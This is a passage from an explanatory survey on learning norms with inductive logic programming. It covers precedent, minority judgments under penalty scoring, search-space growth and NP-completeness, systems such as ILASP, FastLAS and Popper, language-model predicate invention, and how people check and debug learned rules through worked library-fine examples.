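Another option is to learn which reasons take priority over others. The philosopher John Horty has developed an account of how courts do this through precedent. When a judge decides a case for a stated reason, the decision gives that reason priority over all the opposing reasons in the case, and later decisions must respect this priority. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have proposed that machines could acquire normative knowledge in the same way, one decision at a time.

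Suppose Iris returns a novel late while other readers are waiting for it, and the librarian waives the fine because Iris was in hospital. This sets a precedent that being in hospital outweighs lateness and a waiting list together. The librarian must then also waive the fine for the next hospital patient who returns a book late if there is a waiting list, and all the more if there is none. But if that patient had also torn out several pages, the librarian could decide either way, because the precedent did not weigh being in hospital against damage.

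In this system, 50 routine decisions can't outweigh one considered decision. If a second librarian wants to fine a hospital patient because other readers are waiting, the conflict with Iris's case is visible before the decision takes effect. The drawback is that the order of decisions matters. If the second librarian had decided first, the library would have the opposite priority, and a bad early decision stays in force until someone with authority overrules it.

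A system can also abstain and pass disputed cases to a person, as Wardeh and colleagues recommend. But a pensioner then goes without the money while the claim waits for review, and an expert who decides a moral dispute is taking a side, unlike one who corrects an office's mistake about the age limit.

### Do penalties silence minorities?

Suppose a care home asks its 100 residents whether staff may enter their rooms without knocking. Ninety-five say yes and five say no. If each uncovered answer adds a penalty of 1, a rule that lets staff enter every room without knocking scores 6, with 1 for its length and 5 for the objections. Having no rule scores 95. The learner adopts the rule because its score is lower, and counts the five objections as errors, although nobody has made a mistake.

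The researchers who build these systems know that rare examples can be mistaken for noise. In the CAVIAR videos, only 22 of 24,530 examples showed a change in who was meeting whom. Law and colleagues gave each of these a penalty of 100, because with a penalty of 1 ILASP would probably have ignored them and learned nothing. Parac and colleagues warn that their method can lose valid but rare behaviour in the same way, and guard against this by generating extra examples from what the system has already learned. Hocquette and colleagues prove that a rule can never be part of MaxSynth's best solution if it has more literals than the number of positive examples it covers. So MaxSynth would never learn a four-literal norm that protects people in only three recorded cases, however badly those people would suffer without it.

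Defenders of penalties can reply that the care home's data leave out a relevant fact: whose room it is. If the learner may use each resident's wishes, the rule "staff may enter unless the resident objects" has a length of 2 and no errors, so it scores much better than the rule that ignores them. But this works only when each person can have a separate answer. It doesn't work for the one television in the residents' lounge, which is either on or off for everyone after ten o'clock.

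For shared norms like this, a designer can change the weights. In some tests, Law and colleagues gave the rarer label a higher penalty so that both labels had the same total weight. If the lounge vote also split 95 to 5, this method would give each majority answer a penalty of 5 and each minority answer a penalty of 95, for a total of 475 on each side. Five residents would then have as much influence as the other 95. Equal penalties also give more influence to people who contribute more judgments, because each judgment a hypothesis contradicts adds to its total penalty. A librarian who has judged 50 loans would outweigh four colleagues who have judged ten each. No choice of weights is neutral, so the people bound by the rule should know what the weights are and who chose them.

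A penalty-based learner can list every example that its hypothesis leaves uncovered, which makes the overruled judgments easy to find. Someone should check who made those judgments before accepting the rules. Careless mistakes should be scattered among all the judges. If most of the uncovered examples come from the same few people or concern the same kind of case, the learner has probably treated a real disagreement as error or missed a relevant feature.

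## How large a domain can these methods handle?

If a learner's vocabulary lacks a relevant feature, someone can add it. But with each addition, the learner has more rules to search and the people who prepare the cases have more facts to record, so both computing time and human labour limit the size of the domain.

### How quickly the search grows

Suppose a library describes each loan with 20 yes-or-no conditions and allows at most three in a rule. This gives 1,351 possible rule bodies: one with no conditions, 20 with one, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. If conditions can also be negated with `not`, each body with three conditions has eight versions, and the total rises to 9,921.

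Norms often need more than this. A rule about repeat offences has to refer to earlier days, and an institution needs rules with different heads, such as those that start a permission and those that end it.

| What the rules may contain | Possible rules | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three of 20 conditions | 1,351 | 911,925 |
| As above, with negation | 9,921 | 49,208,160 |
| As above, with each condition checked today or on either of the two previous days | 280,961 | 39 billion |
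| As above, with four possible heads | 1,123,844 | 632 billion |

Conditions that relate two things add further possibilities. If a rule may use four variables, there are 16 ways to fill the two slots in "P has borrowed B". Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025) count at least 3,183,545 possible rules for a task with only eight relations and at most four variables and four literals per rule, in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*. Declaring types reduces the number of possible rules. In Law and colleagues' definition, each variable has a single type, so if two of the four variables stand for people and two for books, only four of the 16 ways remain.

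An ASP solver also has to *ground* the rules, which means replacing their variables with actual objects and times. With 1,000 readers and 10,000 books, the library's rule that permits whatever it does not prohibit has ten million instances. If permissions can change daily, it has 3.65 billion in a year. A rule about books that readers actually take out takes much less work to ground, because the solver can skip every combination without a loan. Default permissions and persistent fluents take a lot of work to ground because they apply even when nothing happens. During learning, the solver may also have to ground thousands of candidate rules over every example.

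### Finding a norm is NP-complete

A clever algorithm might avoid most of this search, but probably not always. In *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) study the kind of norm they revised in the traffic simulation, which has a condition, a prohibited or required state, and a deadline. Given traces labelled good or bad, the task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does. They prove that this is NP-complete for both prohibitions and obligations. The same holds for finding a set of norms and for revising an existing norm by no more than a given amount. A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm always finds an answer in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

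The proof for prohibitions turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a set of traces. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so as to satisfy a list of requirements such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". That requirement becomes the good trace

s, u₁, u₂, v₃, t.

Other traces ensure that any successful prohibition comes into force at s, prohibits t and, for each variable, has exactly one of the states uᵢ and vᵢ as a deadline. The good trace then complies only if u₁, u₂ or v₃ is a deadline, because a deadline has to end the prohibition before t. If uᵢ stands for "xᵢ is true" and vᵢ for "xᵢ is false", the deadlines solve the puzzle. A method that always found prohibitions quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

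This result describes the worst case, and many real tasks will be much easier. Still, an exact search is not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on a new institution, and some of the revision tasks in the building simulation never did. Designers therefore have to limit the search, for example by considering only norms close to the current one, as in the traffic experiments, and accept that they may miss the best norm.

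Even a tiny vocabulary allows a huge number of norms. In one example, heavy lorries sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street. The traces record three facts: whether the vehicle is on that street, whether it is a heavy goods vehicle and whether it is going faster than 15 mph. Three facts give eight possible states and 256 sets of states. The condition, the prohibited or required state and the deadline can each be any of these sets, so there are 2 × 256³, or about 34 million, possible norms. A fourth fact raises the number to about 563 trillion. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by three where it should cube, so it gives much lower totals.)

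More encouragingly, Dell'Anna and colleagues also prove that if some set of norms separates the good traces from the bad ones, then a set with no more norms than there are bad traces can do so too. But a set of that size may just describe the bad traces one by one, which would be little help with new behaviour.

They contrast their approach with that of Corapi and colleagues, who state the required outcomes in the same vocabulary as the norms. This gives an ILP system more information about what causes a violation and lets it guarantee that a revision is correct for the use cases. A label such as "this journey ended in a crash" requires less work from the designer, but the system can't then guarantee that a revision is correct.

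### How ILASP, FastLAS and Popper limit the search

ILASP starts by listing every allowed rule, and this step remains a bottleneck, according to *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020). The latest version then proposes a hypothesis, looks for an example that the hypothesis gets wrong and uses that example to rule out other hypotheses.

For the Italian articles on beatings and personal injury, Dovier and colleagues report that learning took 0.24 seconds with the 21 handwritten candidates and 550 seconds with the 93,996 generated ones. Generating the candidates took 204 of those seconds, and analysing the conflicts with examples took 292. For two other groups of articles, generating the candidates would have needed more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

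Listing every possible rule also makes long rules impractical. The library has 20 conditions, each of which can be negated, so raising the limit from three conditions per rule to ten would increase the number of possible rules from 9,921 to about 320 million.

FastLAS, which some of ILASP's researchers also built, never makes ILASP's full list of candidate rules. According to *NeuralFastLAS* (2023), it starts with rules based on the examples, generalizes them without covering anything they should exclude, and reduces the result to a set guaranteed to contain a best hypothesis. This set is often many orders of magnitude smaller than ILASP's list. *LearnAD* (2026), which applies FastLAS to brain networks in Alzheimer's disease, attributes FastLAS's scalability to this smaller set.

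In exchange, FastLAS can learn fewer kinds of program. The first version could not learn recursive rules, and its examples had to state the predicate it was learning. The file-sharing learner learned when a permission ends from violation labels alone, which this version could not have done. The developers planned a second version without these restrictions, but *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026), a guide to version 2.2.0, still lists recursion, choice rules and preferences as advantages of ILASP. Recursion matters for delegated authority, where anyone an authorized person appoints is also authorized.

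Popper, like MaxSynth, generates one small program at a time, and it uses the failed ones to narrow its search. If a rule covers no positive example, adding conditions cannot help, so Popper discards all the longer versions without testing them. Because it doesn't need a full list of possible rules, it can look for longer ones, and the experiments by Cropper and colleagues allowed up to ten conditions. However, the version they describe learns only definite programs, which can be recursive but cannot express an exception such as "except staff" unless someone supplies a positive predicate for it.

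The program Shrinker removes pointless rules before Popper starts. It searches the background knowledge for conditions that can never hold together and for conditions that others make redundant. If every reference book is a book, for instance, no rule needs both conditions. In a test on 419 tasks with a time limit of one hour, ten seconds of preprocessing significantly shortened learning on 178 tasks, by an average of 20 minutes, and lengthened it on 18, by about a second. With a limit of 24 hours, preprocessing cut the learning time for one task about the rules of a game from 6.5 hours to one second, and for another from ten hours to 33 seconds.

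Another source of waste is rules that differ only in the names of their variables. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, prove that recognizing all such duplicates is a hard problem. They use a quick test that misses some duplicates but never discards every copy of a rule. This test cut some of Popper's solving times from over an hour to 17 seconds.

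### Where the normative examples stand

Most of the normative examples are much smaller than these tasks.

| Example | Vocabulary | Rules | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's health claims | 4 conditions | 1 learned, 16 possible | 5 |
| GenEth's driving principle | 5 duties | 5 learned, 18,225 possible | 6 |
| File-sharing repair | 3 agents, 4 blocks | 7 after the repair | 1 trace of 6 downloads |
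| Cancer screening | 15 kinds of event | 7 learned | 869 |
| Italian law on beatings and injury | 2 articles | 93,996 possible | about 22 |

Of these examples with published times, the screening task took the longest, at 40 minutes, and the file-sharing repair took 23 seconds. Computing time is therefore not the main reason the examples are small, although ILASP could not have generated candidates for even a few more articles of the criminal code.

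A large code can be easier to handle in parts. Dovier and colleagues divided 17 articles into four groups and ran ILASP on each group separately. If the library's 20 conditions fell into two unrelated groups of ten, the number of possible rules would drop from 9,921 to 2,322.

The risk is that some norms depend on conditions in both groups. Dovier and colleagues found a judgment in which the victim was injured during a snatch theft. Their encoding classifies this as robbery, but the court convicted the offender of snatch theft. The conflict involves the articles on both theft and injury, so a learner that sees only one group could easily miss it.

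### Who supplies the facts?

Someone has to choose the predicates and decide which of them apply to each case. With 20 predicates and 1,000 loans, that means 20,000 entries, or about 56 hours of work at ten seconds each. If one entry in 100 is wrong, about 18% of the loans will have at least one mistake.

Ten seconds is also an optimistic estimate for a legal predicate. In Italy, causing someone an illness can amount to the crime of personal injury, and courts have disagreed about whether neck pain is an illness. The highest court treated it as one in 2008, but a lower court in Bari decided in 2022 that it was only pain. The usual ways of settling such conflicts don't help, because one favours the higher court and another favours the more recent decision. Anyone who enters `illness(neck_pain)` as input for the learner is therefore taking a side in a legal dispute.

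Dovier and colleagues encoded the law and the judgments by hand, which they describe as a possible bottleneck. They also asked ChatGPT to encode how tightly an object was attached to the victim's body, which helps distinguish snatch theft from robbery. In ChatGPT's rules, physical attachment of any kind implied that the thief had control of the object, and control implied tight attachment. A loosely held handbag would therefore count as tightly attached, and the distinction would disappear.

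### Language models as a source of predicates

Three recent experiments gave language models a larger part of this work and left the search for rules to an ILP system.

In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025), one model proposed predicates, types and mode declarations from sample texts, and another criticized them. A third translated the texts into facts, and MaxSynth searched for the rules. The researchers tested this method on two artificial tasks, each with 100 examples and 10% of the training labels wrong. Accuracy was about 88% with each of four language models on deciding which shoes suit business occasions, and between 77% and 81% on Zendo, a game with a secret rule.

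A rival method, in which a language model writes its hypothesis as computer code, did better on the shoe task (95% to 98%) but much worse on Zendo (47% to 60%), where the rules involve relations between pieces. The ILP system therefore helped most with relational rules. The shoe task resembles a dress code, but the researchers invented its rules. Each description also states outright that a shoe is black, formal or made of leather, whereas a customer complaint rarely states that an advertisement was misleading.

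In the second experiment, the language models had to invent concepts that the text did not mention. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disguised nine types of poker hand as trains so that the models could not rely on knowing the game. Aleph, an older ILP system, learned none of the nine from the basic facts alone, but learned six when each card had a fixed position. The table shows how often Aleph found exactly the right rule with help from each of seven language models.

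| Help from the language model | Correct rule |
|---|---|
| Invents predicates in a single attempt | 58% |
| Also criticizes its own predicates | 73% |
| Also sees the results of running them in Prolog | 80% |
| As above, but without predicates from earlier tasks | 67% |

The rule for a pair requires two *different* cards of the same rank, and Aleph had no way to express "different". The contributions rule for the pensioners' benefit has the same structure, since it requires two different years.

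Self-criticism was less reliable than Prolog and lowered one model's success rate from 62% to 49%. Access to previously invented predicates helped with complicated hands but reduced success on the flush, which depends on a single shared feature, from 100% to 91%. The invented predicates had meaningful names. Other ILP systems leave theirs unnamed, and *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes having a language model name them afterwards.

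In the third experiment, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, 2025) used a language model to turn short stories into logical facts and write the mode declarations. ILASP then learned rules for answering questions such as "Where is Daniel now?" The system solved 15 of 20 types of question perfectly without human help, in an average of 40 seconds. It solved two more after the researchers adjusted the task, in one case by adding a definition of counting.

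The three failures are more informative for anyone interested in norms. One involved stories in which one person gives an object to another. Giving is a three-place relation between giver, object and recipient, and combining such relations with the event calculus produced more possible rules than ILASP could ground in a reasonable time. In the other two, the learner needed several ideas that the stories never state, such as that someone who receives a gift then possesses it. Rules about lending, theft and inheritance need both three-place relations and the idea of possession.

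None of these three experiments used norms or law. Fan and colleagues asked language models to extract rules from real Chinese judgments, but did not use an ILP system. Each rule had to include a condition, a behaviour and a legal consequence, which is close to the form of a logical rule. An obvious next experiment would be to give such rules to ILASP as candidates, use it to select the ones that fit the judgments, and test the result on held-out judgments.

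Language models would not remove the first limit, because every predicate they propose enlarges the search. Ten more conditions would raise the library's 9,921 possible rules to 34,281. Language models could also introduce errors that a logical check cannot detect. If the same model proposes the predicate `misleading` and labels which advertisements are misleading, Prolog can confirm that a rule fits those labels, but not that the labels are right.

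## Can people check and correct the learned rules?

A person still has to judge whether the learned rules are good, whoever proposes the predicates. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) say in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. But someone who supervises a set of learned rules must also be able to predict what the rules will do together, find the faulty rule when a result is wrong, and change it without making correct results wrong.

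### Three clear rules with a surprising effect

Suppose an ILP system has learned these rules from a librarian's past decisions:

```
fine(L)    :- late(L), not excused(L).
excused(L) :- not fined_before(L).
excused(L) :- in_hospital(L).
```

L is a loan, and `fined_before(L)` means that the library's ledger shows an earlier fine for the same borrower. A late return leads to a fine by default, with one exception for borrowers with no earlier fine and another for borrowers in hospital. Each rule is easy to read, and a librarian who prefers not to fine people for a first late return might approve all three.

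Once the library adopts the learned rules, nobody who joins afterwards will ever pay a fine. Under these rules, a late return brings a fine only if the member already has one in the ledger. The librarian used to decide who got a first fine, but new ledger entries now come only from the program, so a new member can return any number of books late without being fined. Only members whom the librarian fined before the change can be fined again.

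### How well do people understand learned programs?

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie called a learning system *ultra-strong* if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. This definition makes comprehensibility measurable, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends measuring it by testing whether people can use a learned hypothesis correctly.

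*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports two such tests. In one, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course read four short programs about family relations. Each relation was named `p`, which gave no clue to its meaning. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds between John and Harry, and tried to give `p` a meaningful name. The averages below combine the scores of students who named the relation correctly, wrongly or not at all.

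| Relation | Rules in the program | Average score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 or 3 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 3 or 4 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 3 or 8 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4.2 | 32 |

The number of rules depended on whether the program defined "parent" as a separate concept. Even though some students saw great-grandparent as eight rules, it had the highest average score. Ancestor was much harder, probably because it is recursive: to find out whether someone is an ancestor, the reader has to apply the same rules again to the next generation. The library's fines have a similar loop, which runs through the ledger. (Everyone saw the ancestor program last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.)

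The other test compared reading rules with working them out. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals and gave examples to 22 students. Thirteen tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. The 21 who did not find the rule averaged 1.8 out of 7 on new questions. After they saw the rules that an ILP system called Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.2. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.3. The learned rules helped, but the students, who had training in logic, still got between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions wrong on average.

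Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Half of these saw explanations while practising on nine positions, and the other half saw only which moves were right. Everyone answered 15 questions before practising and 15 after, five for each length of win.

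| Win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| In one move | no clear difference |
| In two moves | significantly better than practice alone |
| In three moves | significantly worse than before the explanations |

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to absorb and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The rule for one-move wins saves no effort, since a player can just look for the winning move. The rule for three-move wins is too long, and people who remember only part of it may do worse than people who never saw it. The researchers also asked some participants to describe their strategies, and none of the 86 answers about three-move wins was complete and unambiguous.

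The evidence for this account is fairly limited. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and the student group was too small to support firm conclusions. But the harmful result is a reason for caution about giving a busy official a long list of learned rules.

Neither experiment involved norms, and none of the programs behind the explanations contained `not`. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people can follow a default with exceptions, which most normative rules require.

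Better presentation may help people check the rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. Translating the rules into ordinary language is less certain to help. In lessons about electrical circuits, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared language models' explanations with short expert explanations and with no explanation. It concluded that the language models' explanations are not yet sufficient for teaching people.

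### Rejecting a rule while the system is learning

A person can also correct rules during learning, an idea that goes back to the 1990s. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes an ILP system from that decade that asked the user whether each learned rule was correct and looked for another if it was not.

ACUITY, which Symplex uses to generalize forbidden driving actions, gives the user more ways to respond. Ray and Moyle (2021), in *Towards expert-guided elucidation of cyber attacks through interactive inductive logic programming*, designed it for security experts who search large collections of records for signs of an attack. A session works as follows:

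1. The user supplies data and background knowledge and picks one example to explain.
2. Aleph, the ILP system inside ACUITY, builds the most specific rule for that example, searches for a more general one and proposes it.
3. The user accepts the rule, rebuts it, adds a counterexample or restricts the kinds of rule that Aleph may propose.
4. After a rejection, Aleph searches again. After an acceptance, it sets aside every example that the rule explains, and the user picks another.

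*XAI Human-Machine collaboration applied to network security* describes a session in which an expert used Aleph to explain a sequence of four network events that one device had produced 18 times in a day. The expert rejected Aleph's first rule, ruled out a class of rules as too general, and added a counterexample to another proposed rule. After two more restrictions, the expert accepted a rule that the device contacts a particular cloud server at ten minutes past each hour. The rule also matched connections that the original pattern had missed, for a total of 24 that day. The manufacturer then confirmed that the device's code schedules this hourly connection.

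The session needed only one positive and two negative examples because the expert knew which proposed rules to reject. But few norms come with source code against which a learned rule can be checked. A librarian who rejects rules until one looks familiar may accept a rule that matches the librarian's own misunderstanding of the norm.

ACUITY offers little protection against this because it appears to assume that the user's verdict on an example is always correct (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023, *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*). According to the network study, a better system could also challenge the user. For norms, a simple version would show the librarian any past verdict that conflicts with a new restriction.

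Sometimes the user agrees with a verdict but not with the reason. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (2022) handles this by adding an artificial example that fits the bad reason but has the opposite label, so Aleph is penalized if it uses that reason again. If a library's learned rule fines people for having received a reminder, the library could add an invented loan with a reminder and no fine. The invented loan must not have any feature that would justify a fine, or the learner will learn something false from it.

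### Finding the faulty rule

Suppose the library is already using its three rules. Mia, an adult who joined this year, returns a book late for the third time and owes nothing. The librarian thinks Mia should pay.

Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh developed a method for this kind of problem, called *legal debugging*, which borrows from the way programmers trace errors. It is meant for judges who find that the literal wording of a law gives an unacceptable result. *Legal Debugging in Propositional Legal Representation* calls the condition responsible for such a result the *culprit*. The program looks for it by asking the judge about the intended meaning of the law. In Mia's case, the search would go like this:

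1. The program gives no fine, but the librarian wants one. A fine requires a late book and no excuse. The librarian confirms that the book was late, so the problem must lie with the excuse.
2. The program gives Mia an excuse. The librarian doesn't think she has one, so the program turns to the rules about excuses.
3. Mia is not in hospital, and the ledger shows no earlier fine. The librarian confirms both facts.

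The search stops at `excused` because the program reached a wrong conclusion there from correct facts. Only the rule that excuses borrowers with no earlier fine could have produced that conclusion. If the librarian had objected at step 3 that Mia *should* have paid a fine last time, the program could have repeated the search on her second late return and would have ended at the same rule.

The librarian only has to answer questions about Mia, without understanding the whole program. This saves a lot of reading in a long statute, because the search skips every condition that played no part in the result. GenEth helps more simply, by linking each clause of its principle to the cases that the clause covers.

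Legal debugging assumes that the law has one intended meaning and that the judge knows it. Two judges who disagreed about whether Mia deserves an excuse would get different culprits, or none.

*A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) describes another approach, which finds the smallest sets of statements that together cause a contradiction, then uses questions to work out which statement is wrong. In one example, the fault is a forgotten "not". But the theory covers only monotonic logics, which leave out negation as failure, so it doesn't cover Mia's excuse, which depends on a fine being absent from the ledger.

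### Changing a rule without breaking other cases

After finding the culprit, the next step in legal debugging is to look for a way to change the rules, using facts of the case that the rules did not take into account. *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024) points out that revising the rules of PROLEG, a legal reasoning system, by hand takes time and considerable legal expertise.

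The rules ignored two facts about Mia: she has been late before, and she is an adult. There are at least three ways to make her pay:

- delete the rule that excuses borrowers with no earlier fine;
- add `child(L)` to it, so that it excuses only children;
- add `not late_before(L)` to it, so that it excuses only a first late return.

Each change counts as one step under Corapi and colleagues' revision distance, so the librarian can't choose between them by picking the smallest. The librarian therefore reruns the library's four old cases along with Mia's.

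| Loan | Right verdict | Current rules | Delete the rule | Excuse only children | Excuse only a first late return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late again, with an earlier fine | fine | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| Child's first late return | no fine | no fine | **fine** | no fine | no fine |
| Late with an earlier fine, but in hospital | no fine | no fine | no fine | no fine | no fine |
| On time, with an earlier fine | no fine | no fine | no fine | no fine | no fine |
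| Mia's third late return | fine | **no fine** | fine | fine | fine |

The bold verdicts are wrong. Deleting the rule fixes Mia's case but breaks the child's. The other two repairs pass every test, although they treat an adult's first late return differently. The librarian says that such a borrower should get only a warning, which rules out the repair about children. The new verdict joins the test set, and the corrected rule is:

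```
excused(L) :- not fined_before(L), not late_before(L).
```

A second edit, removing the first condition, makes the rule easier to read. Only late returns lead to fines, so anyone with an earlier fine has also been late before, and the first condition is redundant. The shorter rule, `excused(L) :- not late_before(L)`, is two edits from the original instead of one, but it clearly expresses what the librarian meant.

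The library can also compare the old and new programs directly. Leaving age aside, a loan can be late or on time, the borrower can be in hospital or not, and the borrower's record can show no late returns, late returns without a fine, or late returns with a fine. Of these 12 combinations, the repair changes the verdict in only one, a late return by someone who is not in hospital and has been late before but never paid a fine. The librarian can check that case and know that the other 11 verdicts are the same. With a larger vocabulary, a solver could list the differences, much as the designer of the file-sharing institution asked for a list of all violations before tightening the use case.

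Old cases are useful as tests only if a person has confirmed their verdicts. The program wrongly charged nothing for Mia's second late return. If the library had saved that result as correct, the right repair would fail the test.

A judge may be unable to rewrite a rule but still able to decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) studies how to change a verdict by changing only these priorities, and shows that some verdicts can't be changed this way. In the library example, priorities between whole rules can't separate Mia's case from the child's. Ranking the fine above the rule that excuses borrowers with no earlier fine would make Mia pay, but it would also fine the child, just as deleting the excuse would.

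### Evidence from intended users

The most impressive record of experts correcting rules comes from pathology. PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s, interpreted laboratory results and showed the rules behind each interpretation. When the pathologist in charge corrected an interpretation, the system revised its rules to fit. Baskar and colleagues report that PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in some 120 working days, or about six new rules a day, through corrections by a pathologist with no programming experience. It interpreted around 500 reports a day, and both the interpretation and the explanation were right about 92% of the time, which would leave about 40 reports a day with an error in one or the other.

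A commercial successor, in use until October 2022, had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and had interpreted reports on some seven million patients. Neither system used ILP or dealt with norms, but they show that a professional can maintain a large set of rules for years by correcting one case at a time.

The ILP evidence is much more modest. ACUITY's published sessions involve security experts, and the University of Bristol's *BIAS 22*, an account of a talk by Ray, describes the system as a proof of concept. In another study that Baskar and colleagues discuss, a senior radiologist checked a program's diagnoses of 30 chest X-rays and the accompanying explanations, which were taken from a decision tree. The radiologist agreed with 21 of the diagnoses but found the explanations for four of those incomplete or wrong.

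In ethics and law, experts have mostly helped to build or judge these systems in ways other than checking and correcting the learned rules. The ethicists in GenEth's Ethical Turing Test answered questions about dilemmas without having to read the principle or predict its output. Dovier and colleagues consulted legal experts about vocabulary while encoding the Italian Criminal Code, and intend their tool to support lawyers and judges during trials.

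Their tool also marks every rule it learned from a judgment, because earlier judgments in Italy can guide a court but are not part of the legal code. A judge can then see whether a proposed verdict rests on the code or only on earlier judgments, and can set aside a learned rule without questioning the code.

The building simulation of Morris-Martin and colleagues suggests a way to test this with people. Researchers could plant a fault in a set of learned rules, give the rules to lawyers or librarians, and ask them to predict the verdicts in new cases before telling them that the rules contain a fault. They could then measure how many people find the fault, how long it takes them, and how many correct verdicts their repairs make wrong.
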